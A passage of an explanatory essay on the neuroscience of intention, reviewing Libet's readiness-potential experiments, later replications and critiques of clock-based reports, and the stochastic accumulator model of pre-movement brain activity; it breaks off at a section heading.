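# Is the Feeling of Deciding an Evolved Illusion? Evidence from the Neuroscience of Intention and Action

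## What the claim says and what would test it

The feeling of deciding is the experience of forming an intention to act now, just before acting. People ordinarily assume that their decision to move causes the movement. Some scientists think this is a mistake. In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that electrical activity in the brain starts to build up before the moment when people say they first wanted to move. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* recounts that many readers took this result as proof that conscious will is an illusion constructed after the fact. Others have added that the illusion evolved because it is useful, for instance in marking which actions are one's own.

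A woman on the telephone decides to drink her tea when the call ends. This is a distal intention, an intention to do something later. When the call ends, she forms a proximal intention, an intention to do something now, and reaches for the cup. As she picks it up, she has a sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects.

In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2018) illustrates the difference in timing between proximal and distal intentions with a decision to answer a knock at the door now and a decision to write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Libet and most of the researchers who followed him studied proximal intentions, but their participants also had distal ones, since they had agreed at the start of the session to flex a wrist or press a button at some point. *The performance of mind* emphasizes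 this point, arguing that the intention to move was in place before any of the brain activity that Libet measured, and that awareness of the exact timing came late. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie similarly argues that a distal intention continues to operate after the proximal one has formed.

People often reach for things without any feeling of deciding. Mele intends to unlock his office door each morning, but he has nothing to decide because he is not in doubt about what to do. An urge differs from both an intention and a decision, since people often have urges they do not act on and sometimes form an intention to resist one. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) point out in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* that Libet's participants usually settled on the words "wanting" or "urge" for what they had noticed, so it is not obvious that his experiment timed decisions.

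The feeling of deciding also differs from the sense of agency, though the two are easy to confuse because in the case of the cup one follows the other within a second or so. Each can occur without the other. A person who decides to leave the tea alone has made a decision but makes no movement to feel responsible for. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* gives the example of someone who flinches at a loud noise and perceives the flinch as their own movement, though they decided nothing. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates the experiences of deciding, of moving and of causing an effect in the world, and observes that researchers have mostly measured the last and hardly measured the first. An experiment on whether people feel they caused a tone may therefore be weak evidence of whether they felt themselves decide to press the key.

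### Four claims in one sentence

"The feeling of deciding is an evolved illusion" contains at least four claims.

1. The brain is committed to the act before the person is aware of deciding.
2. The feeling is an inference about what caused the act, and not a direct reading of the cause.
3. Conscious intentions do not cause actions.
4. The feeling exists because natural selection favoured it.

Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the next, and they call for quite different experiments.

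To test for early commitment, a researcher needs the time of the commitment and the time of awareness, and both are hard to measure. Some brain activity precedes every action, as it would if people decide with their brains, so earlier activity alone does not show early commitment. The activity has to settle the matter, so that the movement will follow unless something intervenes. For awareness, Triggiani and colleagues distinguish four times that may all differ: when a proximal intention begins in the brain, when the person becomes conscious of it, the time the person later reports, and when they report it. Estimates of awareness also depend heavily on the method. In experiments like Libet's, people report after moving, and their reports put awareness roughly 200 milliseconds before the movement. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, instead interrupted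 people at random moments while they typed lists of words and asked whether they had been about to type the next one. They estimated that conscious intention arises more than a second before the action.

The claim about inference concerns how the feeling of deciding arises. The feeling might depend on the process that starts the movement, much as a petrol gauge depends on a float in the tank. Or people might infer it from surrounding clues, such as whether a fitting thought had come to mind just before, much as a driver can work out how much petrol is left from the miles since the last fill. An experiment can test this by changing the clues while leaving the cause of the movement alone, and seeing whether the feeling changes. The feeling could well depend on both. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, contrast the influential view that people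 infer their agency once they know the consequences of an action with the possibility that the process of selecting the action contributes to the feeling before the action takes place.

Even if the feeling of deciding is entirely an inference, conscious intentions may still cause actions. Suppose a guest in an unfamiliar house presses a switch, the light comes on, and the guest concludes that the switch did it. The guest hasn't seen the wiring, so the conclusion may be wrong if the host pressed another switch at the same moment, though it will usually be right. The guest reasons the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the reasoning alone which switch controls the light. Daniel Wegner uses a similar example of a light with two switches in *The mind's best trick* (2003) to explain his theory that people infer that they willed an action. He then asks whether his evidence means that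 conscious thought does not cause action, and replies, "It does not mean this at all." But Mele reads Wegner's 2002 book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, as making the stronger claim that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the actions they match.

Mele calls that stronger thesis scientific epiphenomenalism. It holds that neither conscious intentions nor their physical correlates are among the causes of bodily movements. He includes the physical correlates so that experiments can bear on the thesis, since no experiment can separate a conscious intention from the brain state that goes with it and observe what each does alone. Whether the intention or only the brain state causes the movement is a question for metaphysics, but experiments can test whether people who form a conscious intention go on to act differently from people who do not. Mele thinks research on implementation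 intentions, plans of the form "when the call ends, I will drink the tea", already provides good evidence that they do.

Early commitment does not show that intentions have no effect on action, either. Mele points out that the burning of a fuse helps cause an explosion even though lighting the fuse caused the burning. Similarly, unconscious brain activity may produce a conscious intention that then helps cause the action. To show otherwise, one would need evidence that the activity reaches the muscles by a route that bypasses the intention, which a gap in time does not provide.

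The evolutionary claim is about how the feeling of deciding originated. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce. A by-product is a trait that accompanies an adaptation but was not itself favoured by selection. Haemoglobin's ability to carry oxygen is an adaptation, for example, while its red colour is a by-product. The feeling of deciding could be either. To make the case that it is an adaptation, someone would have to identify what the feeling does for an animal, show that it has this effect, and explain why the animal could not manage as well without it.

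An adaptation can be accurate. Natural selection presumably favoured our tree-dwelling ancestors' ability to judge the distance to a branch because their estimates were good enough to jump by. It can also favour errors that do little harm, as when a walker is startled by a stick that looks like a snake. So a good evolutionary explanation of the feeling of deciding would leave open whether the feeling is accurate. In a passage of his book that Mele quotes, Wegner compares the feeling to a compass. He is right that a compass does not steer the ship, but sailors carry compasses because they mostly point north.

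This evolutionary story is hard to combine with the claim that conscious intentions do nothing, because selection can only favour a trait that affects what an animal does. A feeling with no effects would have to be a by-product of brain processes that did have effects. Wegner avoids the problem by proposing that the feeling alerts people that an action was probably theirs. Mele notes that alerting is itself a way of causing something. A person who feels that they knocked over a cup may apologise, or put the next one further from the edge. The feeling could therefore affect later acts without helping to produce the one it accompanies, and the two claims are compatible only in this limited form.

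Only some of these claims would make the feeling of deciding an illusion. If the brain commits to an action before the person feels they have decided, the feeling is misleading about when the decision was made. If conscious intentions don't cause actions, the feeling is misleading about the cause, which is worse. The feeling would not be wrong just because it is an inference or because it evolved.

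### What a scalp recording picks up

Much of the evidence about timing comes from electroencephalography, or EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp with electrodes. Biasiucci, Franceschiello and Murray (2019), in *Electroencephalography*, compare methods of recording from the brain to ways of covering a football match. A fine electrode that records one nerve cell is like a reporter beside the coach who can hear what she says. A reporter in the press box hears the nearby commentators over the hum of the crowd. EEG is like a reporter on a hotel balcony outside the stadium, who hears the roar when the home side scores but can't hear any conversation.

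EEG detects the combined signals of many nerve cells. Nerve cells send signals down their fibres as action potentials, which are large but so brief that neighbouring cells rarely fire closely enough together for their signals to add up at a distance. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* gives their duration as about a third of a millisecond. The voltages that arise where one cell receives a signal from another are much smaller, but they last 10 to 20 milliseconds, so they overlap. Many of these cells also lie parallel to one another in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, so their fields reinforce each other. EEG's great strength is that it follows the resulting activity in real time. It is poor at locating the source of that activity, because current spreads through the brain and skull, and the source need not lie under the electrode that detects the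 signal.

The most important signal here is the readiness potential (RP), a slow negative shift in voltage that begins roughly 0.5 to 2 seconds before a self-initiated movement. It is small. In an experiment on button presses, *The Readiness Potential Reflects the Reliability of Action Consequence* found average peaks of about 9.5 and 11.3 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the top of the head, depending on how predictable the result of the press was. Other brain activity, the heart, the eyes and nearby computer screens also contribute to the recording, and *How Electroencephalogram Reference Influences the Movement Readiness Potential?* describes the RP as typically not visible in a single trial.

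Researchers get round this by averaging. Suppose that the recording in trial *i*, at time *t* before the movement, is the sum of a signal that is the same every time and noise that is not:

*xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t)*

Averaging *N* such trials leaves *s(t)* unchanged, but the noise partly cancels because it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. If the noise has a typical size of σ in one trial and is independent from trial to trial, its typical size in the average is σ/√*N*. For example, background noise of 20 microvolts would swamp a 10-microvolt RP in one trial, but averaging would reduce the noise to about 3 microvolts after 40 trials and 2 after 100. Triggiani and colleagues give 40 or more trials as the usual number for an RP.

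*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) describes movement-locked averaging. Researchers mark when each movement starts, cut out a stretch of EEG around it, for example from two seconds before to half a second after, and average the stretches with the movements lined up. The gradual slope of the RP emerges from this procedure, and two features of the procedure limit what one can infer from the slope.

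The equation assumes that the same *s(t)* is present in every trial, which may not be true. Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Assessment of a single trial impact on the amplitude*, when they studied how signals from the internal organs reach the cortex during sleep and waking. Responses there may appear under some conditions and be absent under others. The signal's timing can also vary. For example, it might jump abruptly from zero to its full height one second before the movement in one trial, 0.9 seconds before it in another, and so on down to 0.1 seconds in the tenth. The average of these ten trials would climb steadily for a whole second, even though the signal doesn't climb gradually in any of them.

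Movement-locked averages also include only the stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement. Someone who studied the weather only in the hour before each downpour would always find clouds, but would not learn how often clouds pass without rain. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to all measures of this kind, since the same activity might also occur when no action is on the way. Without further argument, then, we can't treat the start of an averaged RP as the moment the brain became committed to anything.

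### The parts of the brain that move a hand

Haggard, in *Human volition* (2008), lists the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), the front of the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex among the regions behind voluntary action. The pre-SMA lies just in front of the supplementary motor area (SMA), which is on the inner surface of each half of the brain, near the top. Armstrong and colleagues describe the SMA as helping to prepare short sequences of movement from memory, and report that the pre-SMA is active earlier and more strongly when people choose when to move than when a signal prompts them.

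The parietal cortex lies further back. Neuroscientists traditionally linked it to movements that respond to something outside the body, and linked the SMA to movements that people start on their own. *Engaging distributed cortical and cerebellar networks through motor execution, observation, and imagery* notes that this division has become less clear, because parietal activity also accompanies self-initiated movement and the awareness of moving. Both circuits converge on the primary motor cortex, which sends commands down the spinal cord to the muscles. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand.

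The RP reflects this anatomy. Its early part, which starts one or two seconds before the movement, comes largely from the SMA, the pre-SMA and the neighbouring mid-cingulate cortex. From about 400 milliseconds before the movement, the slope steepens and the activity becomes strongest over the motor areas on the side of the brain opposite the hand that is about to move. Armstrong and colleagues take the early part to reflect general planning and the late part to reflect preparation of the particular limb. If that is right, a person whose RP began a second ago might not yet have prepared a particular hand to move, which matters for the question of what the brain was committed to.

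### Free will

Beyond these four claims, the debate over free will also depends on what freedom requires, which no recording can settle. Compatibilists, for example, hold that free will could exist even if earlier events determined everything people do, so for them an unconscious cause of a decision need not rule it out. Triggiani and colleagues question whether a person has to be aware of an intention, as an intention, in order to act freely. People seem to open doors and turn on lights freely, yet they probably don't notice themselves intending to. *Beyond Button Presses* asks whether neuroscientists who make claims about free will and moral responsibility have been studying the right kind of action. The question is reasonable because a participant flexing a wrist has no reason to prefer one moment to the next, whereas someone deciding whether to accept a job usually cares which option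 they choose.

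## Reported moments of intention compared with scalp recordings

In 1964, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke found a way to average the brain activity that precedes movements people start on their own. Researchers can average the brain's response to a flash of light by starting at the flash, but the activity leading up to a movement is already over when the movement comes. Kornhuber and Deecke therefore stored the EEG and muscle activity on tape and analysed the tape backwards from each movement, as they recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1990). Deecke calls this method reverse averaging, another name for movement-locked averaging, in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*.

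Kornhuber and Deecke (1965), in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen*, reported on 12 healthy people in 94 experiments of more than 100 movements each. Before people voluntarily moved a hand or foot, a slow negative voltage built up to 10 to 15 microvolts. Kornhuber and Deecke named it the Bereitschaftspotential, German for readiness potential.

The early start of the RP was surprising because people who flick a finger on a whim don't usually feel that they have been working up to it for a second. Either the feeling of deciding also begins earlier than people would think, or the brain starts to prepare before the person feels anything. Libet timed the feeling to find out which.

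### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity*, tested six college students and got usable data from five, because one student's readiness potentials were too faint. Each student lay back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen, where a spot of light ran clockwise around the edge once every 2.56 seconds. The screen was marked like a clock face, and the spot took about 43 milliseconds to cross each marked "second".

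The student looked at the centre of the screen, let the spot complete one circle, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. To discourage planning, Libet and colleagues usually told the students to let the urge "appear on its own at any time". Electrodes on the forearm detected the first muscle activity, which served as time zero. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been at the moment of interest. A computer averaged the scalp recordings from each series of 40 trials into a single RP.

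Students timed a different event in each kind of series. In one, they reported when they first became aware of wanting to move (W time). In another, they reported when they became aware of moving (M time). In the third, they stayed still and reported when they felt a faint pulse, which the experimenter delivered to the back of the hand at an unpredictable moment. The students attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually one a week.

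Libet and colleagues also varied how the students reported the moment of awareness. In some sessions, the students read a time off the dial. In others, the spot stopped somewhere on the dial, and they said only whether their awareness had come before, after, or just as the spot reached that position. The two methods gave similar times.

On average the students placed W 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active and M 86 milliseconds before. In the series without planning, the RP began 535 milliseconds before. Libet used rounder figures in 1985, putting the RP at about 550 milliseconds before the movement and W at about 200. They give this timeline:

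| Time before the muscle becomes active | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1,000 ms | RP begins, in series with some planning |
| about 550 ms | RP begins, in series without planning |
| about 200 ms | Reported awareness of wanting to move (W) |
| about 150 ms | The same, corrected by the skin-pulse control |
| about 85 ms | Reported awareness of moving (M) |
| 0 ms | Muscle becomes active |

The correction in the fourth row comes from the series with pulses. The students reported feeling the pulse 47 milliseconds before it arrived, on average. Nobody can feel a pulse that hasn't happened yet, so they must have been misreading the clock. If they made the same error when they timed their urges, one can subtract it:

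*corrected W = −200 − (−50) = −150 ms*

The correction widens the gap between the RP and W from about 350 milliseconds to about 400. But it assumes that people misjudge the time of an urge by as much as they misjudge the time of a touch. Libet and colleagues had trained the students to time the pulses by telling them how close their estimates were. They could not do the same for urges because nobody knew when the urges had actually occurred.

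That training seems to have affected the reported times. Triggiani and colleagues describe how Dominik and colleagues repeated the whole experiment in 2018 without it. W came 105 milliseconds later than Libet's average, or about 99 milliseconds before the movement. The reported time of the pulse came 193 milliseconds later than Libet's average, or about 146 milliseconds after the real pulse. Libet's subtraction would then move W earlier instead of later, to −245 milliseconds. The corrected figure deserves little weight, although an error of 100 milliseconds either way would still leave W well after the start of the RP.

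### Series with and without planning

The students sometimes recalled having planned, shortly beforehand, to move soon. They could distinguish this from the specific urge to move, and Libet and colleagues asked them to time only the urge. In the 12 series where some movements involved such planning, the RP began about a second before the movement and about 800 milliseconds before W. The gap between the RP and W shrinks to about 500 milliseconds if one dates the RP from the point where the last 90 per cent of the area under its curve begins.

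Some of the activity in those 800 milliseconds may therefore have accompanied a conscious plan. Libet and colleagues replied that even in these series the students reported planning only a minority of the movements, but they based their main argument on 20 series in which the students said every movement had been spontaneous. In those 20 series, the average gap was about 350 milliseconds.

In five series of spontaneous movements, the RP started much later, about 270 milliseconds before the movement. That is only 87 milliseconds before W, although the gap grows to 334 milliseconds if the start is again measured by area. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on how one decides where a noisy curve leaves zero. Libet and colleagues judged this by eye and had a second investigator check. *From intention to action* (Jeay-Bizot, 2026), a dissertation on the brain activity before voluntary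 actions, shows that the choice of zero matters too. Researchers usually pick an early stretch of the recording as a baseline and subtract its average voltage from the rest, which can change both when an early signal appears to start and how large it appears.

### Libet's conclusion and the conscious veto

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually starts even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. In more careful wording than many later summaries use, they wrote that the brain "evidently 'decides' to initiate or, at the least ..." before the person is aware of any decision. Someone who packs a bag has prepared to travel but may still be undecided about going. If the RP reflects only preparation, the experiment does not show when the brain became committed.

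Libet and colleagues also suggested that a person might still have time to consciously stop the movement, since W came 150 to 200 milliseconds before it. They called this a conscious "veto". The students reported that they sometimes felt an urge, let it pass, and waited for another. In 1985 Libet developed the idea into the view that conscious will does not start voluntary acts but can permit or prevent them. However, the original experiment provided little evidence for the veto, because the averages included only trials that ended in a movement. There was therefore no RP for the urges that the students let pass.

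Libet and colleagues made a second exception, which gets less attention. They did not think their result ruled out conscious initiation when people deliberate about whether to act or which action to take. But they did expect the result to apply to other spontaneous acts.

In some series, the students also reported a few movements that surprised them because they had noticed no urge beforehand. These movements were voluntary in the sense that nothing outside prompted them. If the reports are right, people can sometimes move without first feeling that they want to, even when they are watching for that feeling.

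### What averaging does to the gap

Averaging 40 recordings can make the gap look larger than it is. In the earlier example of ten trials, the brain signal jumps abruptly at times spread evenly from 1 second to 0.1 seconds before the movement. If the person becomes aware of wanting to move at the exact moment of each jump, the average W is 0.55 seconds before the movement, but the averaged signal starts to rise 1 second before it. The experimenter would find a gap of 0.45 seconds, even though the true gap was zero in every trial.

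Libet and colleagues considered the possibility that the RPs began at widely different times. They pointed out that in 26 of 36 series, no individual W report came before the start of the averaged RP. This doesn't rule out a wide spread, because no W would come before it in the ten imaginary trials either. They also replied that the RPs in the spontaneous series rose rather abruptly, which a few unusually early trials could not produce. That is a better argument, but it addresses only a few early trials, not a broad spread. Their published standard errors suggest that W varied by somewhat over 100 milliseconds from trial to trial in a typical series. If the start of the RP varied as much, averaging could account for part of the 350 milliseconds, though probably not all of it.

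They also anticipated the objection that the activity might drift at random and the brain might decide only when that activity crosses a threshold, perhaps around W. They answered that something would still have to start the drift at the beginning of the averaged RP, an assumption that later accumulator models reject.

### Forty years of repetitions

In *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) collected every experiment they could find in which people chose when to make a set movement and reported when they had intended it or noticed it. They found 43 studies with a total of 804 participants and a median of 14 per study.

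Most of these studies could not test Libet's claim that brain activity begins before people report intending to move, because they did not report when the activity began. Only six studies, with 53 people in total, provided the gap between the start of the brain activity and W. The average gap was 479 milliseconds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how precisely the studies estimate that average, of 344 to 614. The prediction interval, which shows where the true gap in another study of this kind would probably fall, ran from 116 to 842 milliseconds, so the brain activity starts before W even at the low end.

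Six more studies had recorded brain activity but gave no onset times, and Braun and colleagues could not obtain them from the researchers. They also found signs that studies with smaller gaps were missing from the literature. A standard adjustment for these missing studies reduced the average gap to 422 milliseconds. With so few studies, the adjustment is little better than a guess, but it suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

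Braun and colleagues had far more data on the other times. Across 33 studies, the average W was 122 milliseconds before the movement, later than in Libet's experiment. The average M was 13 milliseconds after the movement, whereas Libet had found it before the movement. To make the studies comparable, Braun and colleagues measured all times relative to the first muscle activity. Where a study had recorded only a button press, they assumed the muscle had become active 60 milliseconds earlier.

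These averages do not add up because each comes from a different set of studies. The brain activity began 698 milliseconds before the movement on average, and 698 minus 122 is 576, not 479. One therefore can't draw a single timeline from the meta-analysis as one can from Libet's study, where the same five students provided all the figures. The six studies also differed in what they measured. Some used the RP, while others used a related signal tied to one hand, and they determined the onset of these signals in different ways.

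The meta-analysis therefore supports Libet's order of events, though it rests on little data. It can't show whether the clock measures the moment people became aware of their intention, because all 33 studies could share the same error if people infer W from something else.

### Can people time an urge with a clock?

Libet and colleagues had already noticed that the order of the tasks made a difference. The students placed W 240 milliseconds before the movement when they did the M series first in a session, and 191 milliseconds before it when they did the W series first. The difference was borderline significant, and Libet and colleagues thought it unimportant compared with a gap of several hundred milliseconds.

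The order in which people learn to make the two reports seems more important for the question of what W, the reported time of intention, is. In experiments by Dominik and colleagues in 2017 and by Sanford and colleagues in 2020, one group timed their movements first and their intentions second, and the other group did the reverse. Braun and colleagues recount that only the people who timed their movements first produced Libet's pattern, in which W comes earlier than M, the reported time of movement. Those who began with intentions placed W and M about equally far ahead of the actual movement. It is as if they had no separate moment of intention to report until they had learned to report the movement. Libet's students would not have shown this, since they did both kinds of series week after week.

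Bredikhin and colleagues (2023), at HSE University in Moscow, repeated the comparison with EEG in *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move*. People made 40 movements in each task and did not know during the first what the second would be. As in the earlier study, people who had already timed their movements gave an earlier W. But even those who timed their intentions first placed W and M at different times. The researchers take this to mean that W reflects the intention to move at least to some extent, and suggest that practice explains the earlier W.

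Practice could produce the same order effect in two ways, though. Timing the movement first might teach people to tell the urge from the movement, or it might teach them what answer to give. A person who has spent 40 trials reporting when they moved, and must now report when they wanted to move, can work out that the second answer should be earlier.

Asking people to watch for an urge may also change when they move. *Voluntary movement initiation is associated with cardiac input in Libet's task* (Germanova, Studenova and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed recordings from 34 of the Moscow participants. When people had to report their urge, they tended to press the button while the heart was relaxing and refilling. Germanova and colleagues suggest that signals from the heart bias the experience of the urge. The finding needs repeating, especially since the brain's response to the heartbeat did not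 differ between the two tasks.

### Events after the movement

In 2007, Hakwan Lau and colleagues found that stimulating the brain after a movement could change W, which should not happen if W were a direct reading of the moment of awareness. They applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces a brief current in the brain beneath, to the pre-SMA. Compared with a sham pulse, a pulse at the moment of the movement shifted W 9 milliseconds earlier, and a pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement shifted it 16 milliseconds earlier. Pulses half a second or more after the movement had no such effect, and neither did pulses to the primary motor cortex.

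William Banks and Eve Isham used a simpler method in 2009. Their button gave no click that people could feel, and a beep seemed to mark the press but came 5 to 60 milliseconds after it. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press, and they usually placed the decision after the muscle had started to act. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and the reported time of the decision (W) was 44 milliseconds later.

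Both experiments suggest that people work out W partly from when they think they moved, but other evidence limits this conclusion. Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole found in 2007 that a tone following the movement left W unchanged if people knew beforehand that they would have to time their intention. When they learned only afterwards which event to report, they gave about the same time for the intention, the movement and the tone. So people who are attending to an intention may have information about its timing that they otherwise lose. In 2015 Zachary Douglas and colleagues passed a weak direct current through the scalp over the primary motor cortex, and in other sessions over a parietal area. This moved W 60 to 70 milliseconds earlier without moving M. If people worked out W only from the felt movement, W and M should have moved together.

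Douglas and colleagues also found that brain activity before the movement and activity after it each helped to predict W. The most likely interpretation of these experiments is that people combine an experience from before the movement with evidence from after it. This bears only indirectly on the claim that the feeling of deciding is an inference, because the experiments changed the time that people reported. People can misjudge when a real experience happened, just as a witness can be wrong by an hour about when they heard a car outside.

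Shifts of 16, 44 or even 70 milliseconds are also too small to close the 350-millisecond gap between the start of the RP and W. They matter more for the interval between W and the movement, where Libet placed the veto. That interval averaged 122 milliseconds, so an error of 70 milliseconds would be more than half of it.

### Does an early RP go with an early intention?

If the activity at the start of the RP leads to the conscious intention, an early RP should go with an early W. Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 with eight people. They averaged the trials with early and late W separately and compared the RPs. Triggiani and colleagues report that the RP instead began later in the trials with an early W.

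Haggard and Eimer had more success with another signal, the lateralized readiness potential (LRP). It is the part of the RP that differs between the two sides of the brain according to which hand is about to move. Researchers calculate it from the voltages over the left and right motor areas, *V*ₗ and *V*ᵣ:

*LRP = ½ [(V*ₗ* − V*ᵣ*) before right-hand movements + (V*ᵣ* − V*ₗ*) before left-hand movements]*

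Activity that is equal on both sides cancels out, so the LRP departs from zero only when the brain prepares one hand more than the other. Haggard and Eimer found that its onset varied roughly with W, both when people were told which hand to use and when they chose for themselves. This made preparation of a particular hand a better candidate than the early RP for whatever people notice when they feel an urge.

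The result has not held up well. Alexander Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 and found no relation between W and the LRP. Bredikhin and colleagues found that the onset of the ordinary RP did not vary with W in either of their groups.

The missing correlation is weak evidence that the RP and W are unrelated, because W includes errors in reading the clock and nobody can see the RP clearly in a single trial. But anyone who uses the gap to claim that the brain decides 350 milliseconds before the person knows of it has to show that the start of the RP and W belong to the same chain of events, and these experiments give little evidence that they do.

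Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller compared W with the LRP in 2002. Braun and colleagues summarise the result as the reverse of Libet's, since the conscious intention came before the LRP. The brain may therefore begin to prepare a specific hand only after the person has decided to move, which would fit the late-decision account. This is uncertain, because the LRP shows when the brain begins to favour one hand, and the brain might decide to move now before it chooses which hand to use. The LRP is also a small signal, so it will seem to start late if it has to grow before it stands out from the noise.

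The RP may still be related to awareness. Gavenas (2023) notes that it accompanies the awareness people report when an experimenter interrupts them, even though it does not correlate with the W they report afterwards. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) proposes that the RP contributes to people's reports of intention, and in some experiments triggers them, but causes neither the intention nor the action. People told to watch for an urge might be detecting a slow change in the state of the motor areas. On this view, the RP would come before W in every experiment, as it does, but that order would not show when the person decided.

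### Suggestible reports

A more recent experiment changed only what people believed about the clock. *When the Clock Lies* describes an online version of Libet's task with 240 participants. After each movement, a clock hand appeared at a fixed position, and people said whether they had decided to move before that time, after it or "right now". The experimenters told one group that the position was random and falsely told the other that it was an AI system's prediction of when they had decided. The second group answered "right now" more often.

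The false prediction worked best when it was only 75 milliseconds later than the person's own estimate of W. This fits the idea that people have no distinct moment of intention to consult. But it would also fit a real experience of intention without a sharply defined start, since people would then also accept a small error more readily than a large one.

One study in Jeay-Bizot's dissertation estimates when an intention forms by measuring how suggestible people's reports of it are, instead of taking the reported time at face value. The reasoning is plausible, since a suggestion should have less influence on people who have a clear experience to check it against. This method put the onset of intention closer to the onset of the brain signals than clock reports do.

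If the method is sound, part of Libet's gap comes from the clock, and the intention forms earlier than people say. The method will need testing on cases where the right answer is known, such as the skin pulse, where an experimenter could check whether suggestibility picks out the moment the pulse arrived. Even then, the result may not carry over to intentions, because an intention may not begin as sharply as a pulse. Jeay-Bizot concludes more broadly that nobody has yet shown a decision to be present in the brain before the person is aware of it.

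### What a report made afterwards can establish

Libet's clock is better for comparing two reported times than for establishing when either event occurred. Across the 23 studies where Braun and colleagues could compare the two, people placed W 134 milliseconds before M. A systematic error in reading the dial would affect both reports, so it would largely cancel out in the difference between them. Such differences can show that people distinguish wanting to move from moving, or that a stimulus or an instruction changes one report but not the other.

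The reports also support the modest claim that averaged brain activity before a movement has usually begun to change by the moment people later report first wanting to move. No known bias of the clock is large enough to reverse this order, but averaging and the choice of baseline make the size of the gap uncertain.

People may have been aware of an intention before W, the time they later gave for first feeling it. Libet and colleagues admitted that an urge might have an early phase that people are conscious of but can't recall afterwards. They set the idea aside as having no support and no direct test. Yet memory often works that way with things that come on gradually. A passenger reading on a train may say afterwards that they noticed the rain as they pulled into York, even though they would have said it was raining if asked ten minutes earlier.

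## Models of the build-up before movement and their tests

The RP usually begins before people report wanting to move. The feeling of deciding therefore comes too late only if the brain has already decided when the RP begins, and researchers disagree about that. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes two positions. On the early-decision account, the brain decides to move when the RP first departs from baseline, and the rest of the build-up results from that decision. On the late-decision account, the brain decides very shortly before the movement, after most of the build-up has occurred. People would then be roughly right about when they decide.

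An average can build up steadily before a movement even when nothing is driving the underlying signal towards one. For decades most researchers treated the slope as a sign of planning and preparation, and it looks like preparation because it rises steadily for a second and ends in a movement.

### Why random drift averages to a ramp

Suppose an investor sells a share when its price first reaches £10. The price wanders up and down, and nobody is steering it towards £10. If the investor lines up the price charts from 100 such sales at the moment of sale and averages them, the average climbs smoothly to £10. Just before each sale the price was a little under £10, because prices rarely jump. A week earlier it could have been almost anything, so the average at that point is close to the usual price. Few of the 100 charts look like the average, and the start of the climb is not when the investor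 decided to sell.

The climb appears because each chart stops at a fixed level and because the price at any moment is close to the price a moment earlier, a property called autocorrelation. Die rolls aren't autocorrelated. So if someone rolls a die until a six comes up, repeats this many times, and averages the runs lined up by their final roll, the average stays flat until that roll.

The brain's electrical activity is strongly autocorrelated, and movement-locked averaging includes only the stretches that ended in a movement. If people tend to move when some fluctuating signal is high, the average will contain a ramp, whether or not it is related to a decision.

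### The stochastic accumulator

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, turned this idea into a model of Libet's task. They adapted it from research on perception. To explain how long people take to judge what they are seeing, psychologists often suppose that the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. People in Libet's task have no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and colleagues fed the same mechanism with noise and a weak, constant push. At each small step of time Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

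*Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt*

Here *I* is the push, which represents the general pressure to move soon, since participants know that each trial should end in a movement. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains *x* faster the higher it gets. The last term is the noise, where *ξ* is a fresh random number at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *c* sets the size of the noise. Each trial starts with *x* at 0, and the model produces a movement when *x* first reaches the threshold.

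Schurger and colleagues set *c* at 0.1 and used steps of a thousandth of a second. The values that best matched people's behaviour were *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, *x* rises until the leak cancels the push:

*I − kx = 0, so x = I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22*

This is below the threshold, so the model would wait for ever. With noise, *x* varies around 0.22 with a standard deviation of

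*c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1*

The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, less than one standard deviation, so an ordinary fluctuation is enough to trigger a movement, usually within several seconds. Schurger and colleagues note that if the threshold were doubled, *x* would essentially never reach it.

The model depends on the square root in the noise term. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Scaling each step by √Δ*t* keeps the typical size of a second's noise the same, however finely the second is divided. If the noise were scaled by Δ*t*, as the push is, *x* would vary by only about 0.003 around 0.22, and the model would again never produce a movement.

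The leak determines how long a fluctuation lasts. Once *x* has settled around 0.22, its correlation with its value *t* seconds earlier is e^(−*kt*), which is 0.61 after one second and 0.37 after two. The ramp in the average therefore lasts a second or two, much like the RP.

### What the model fitted

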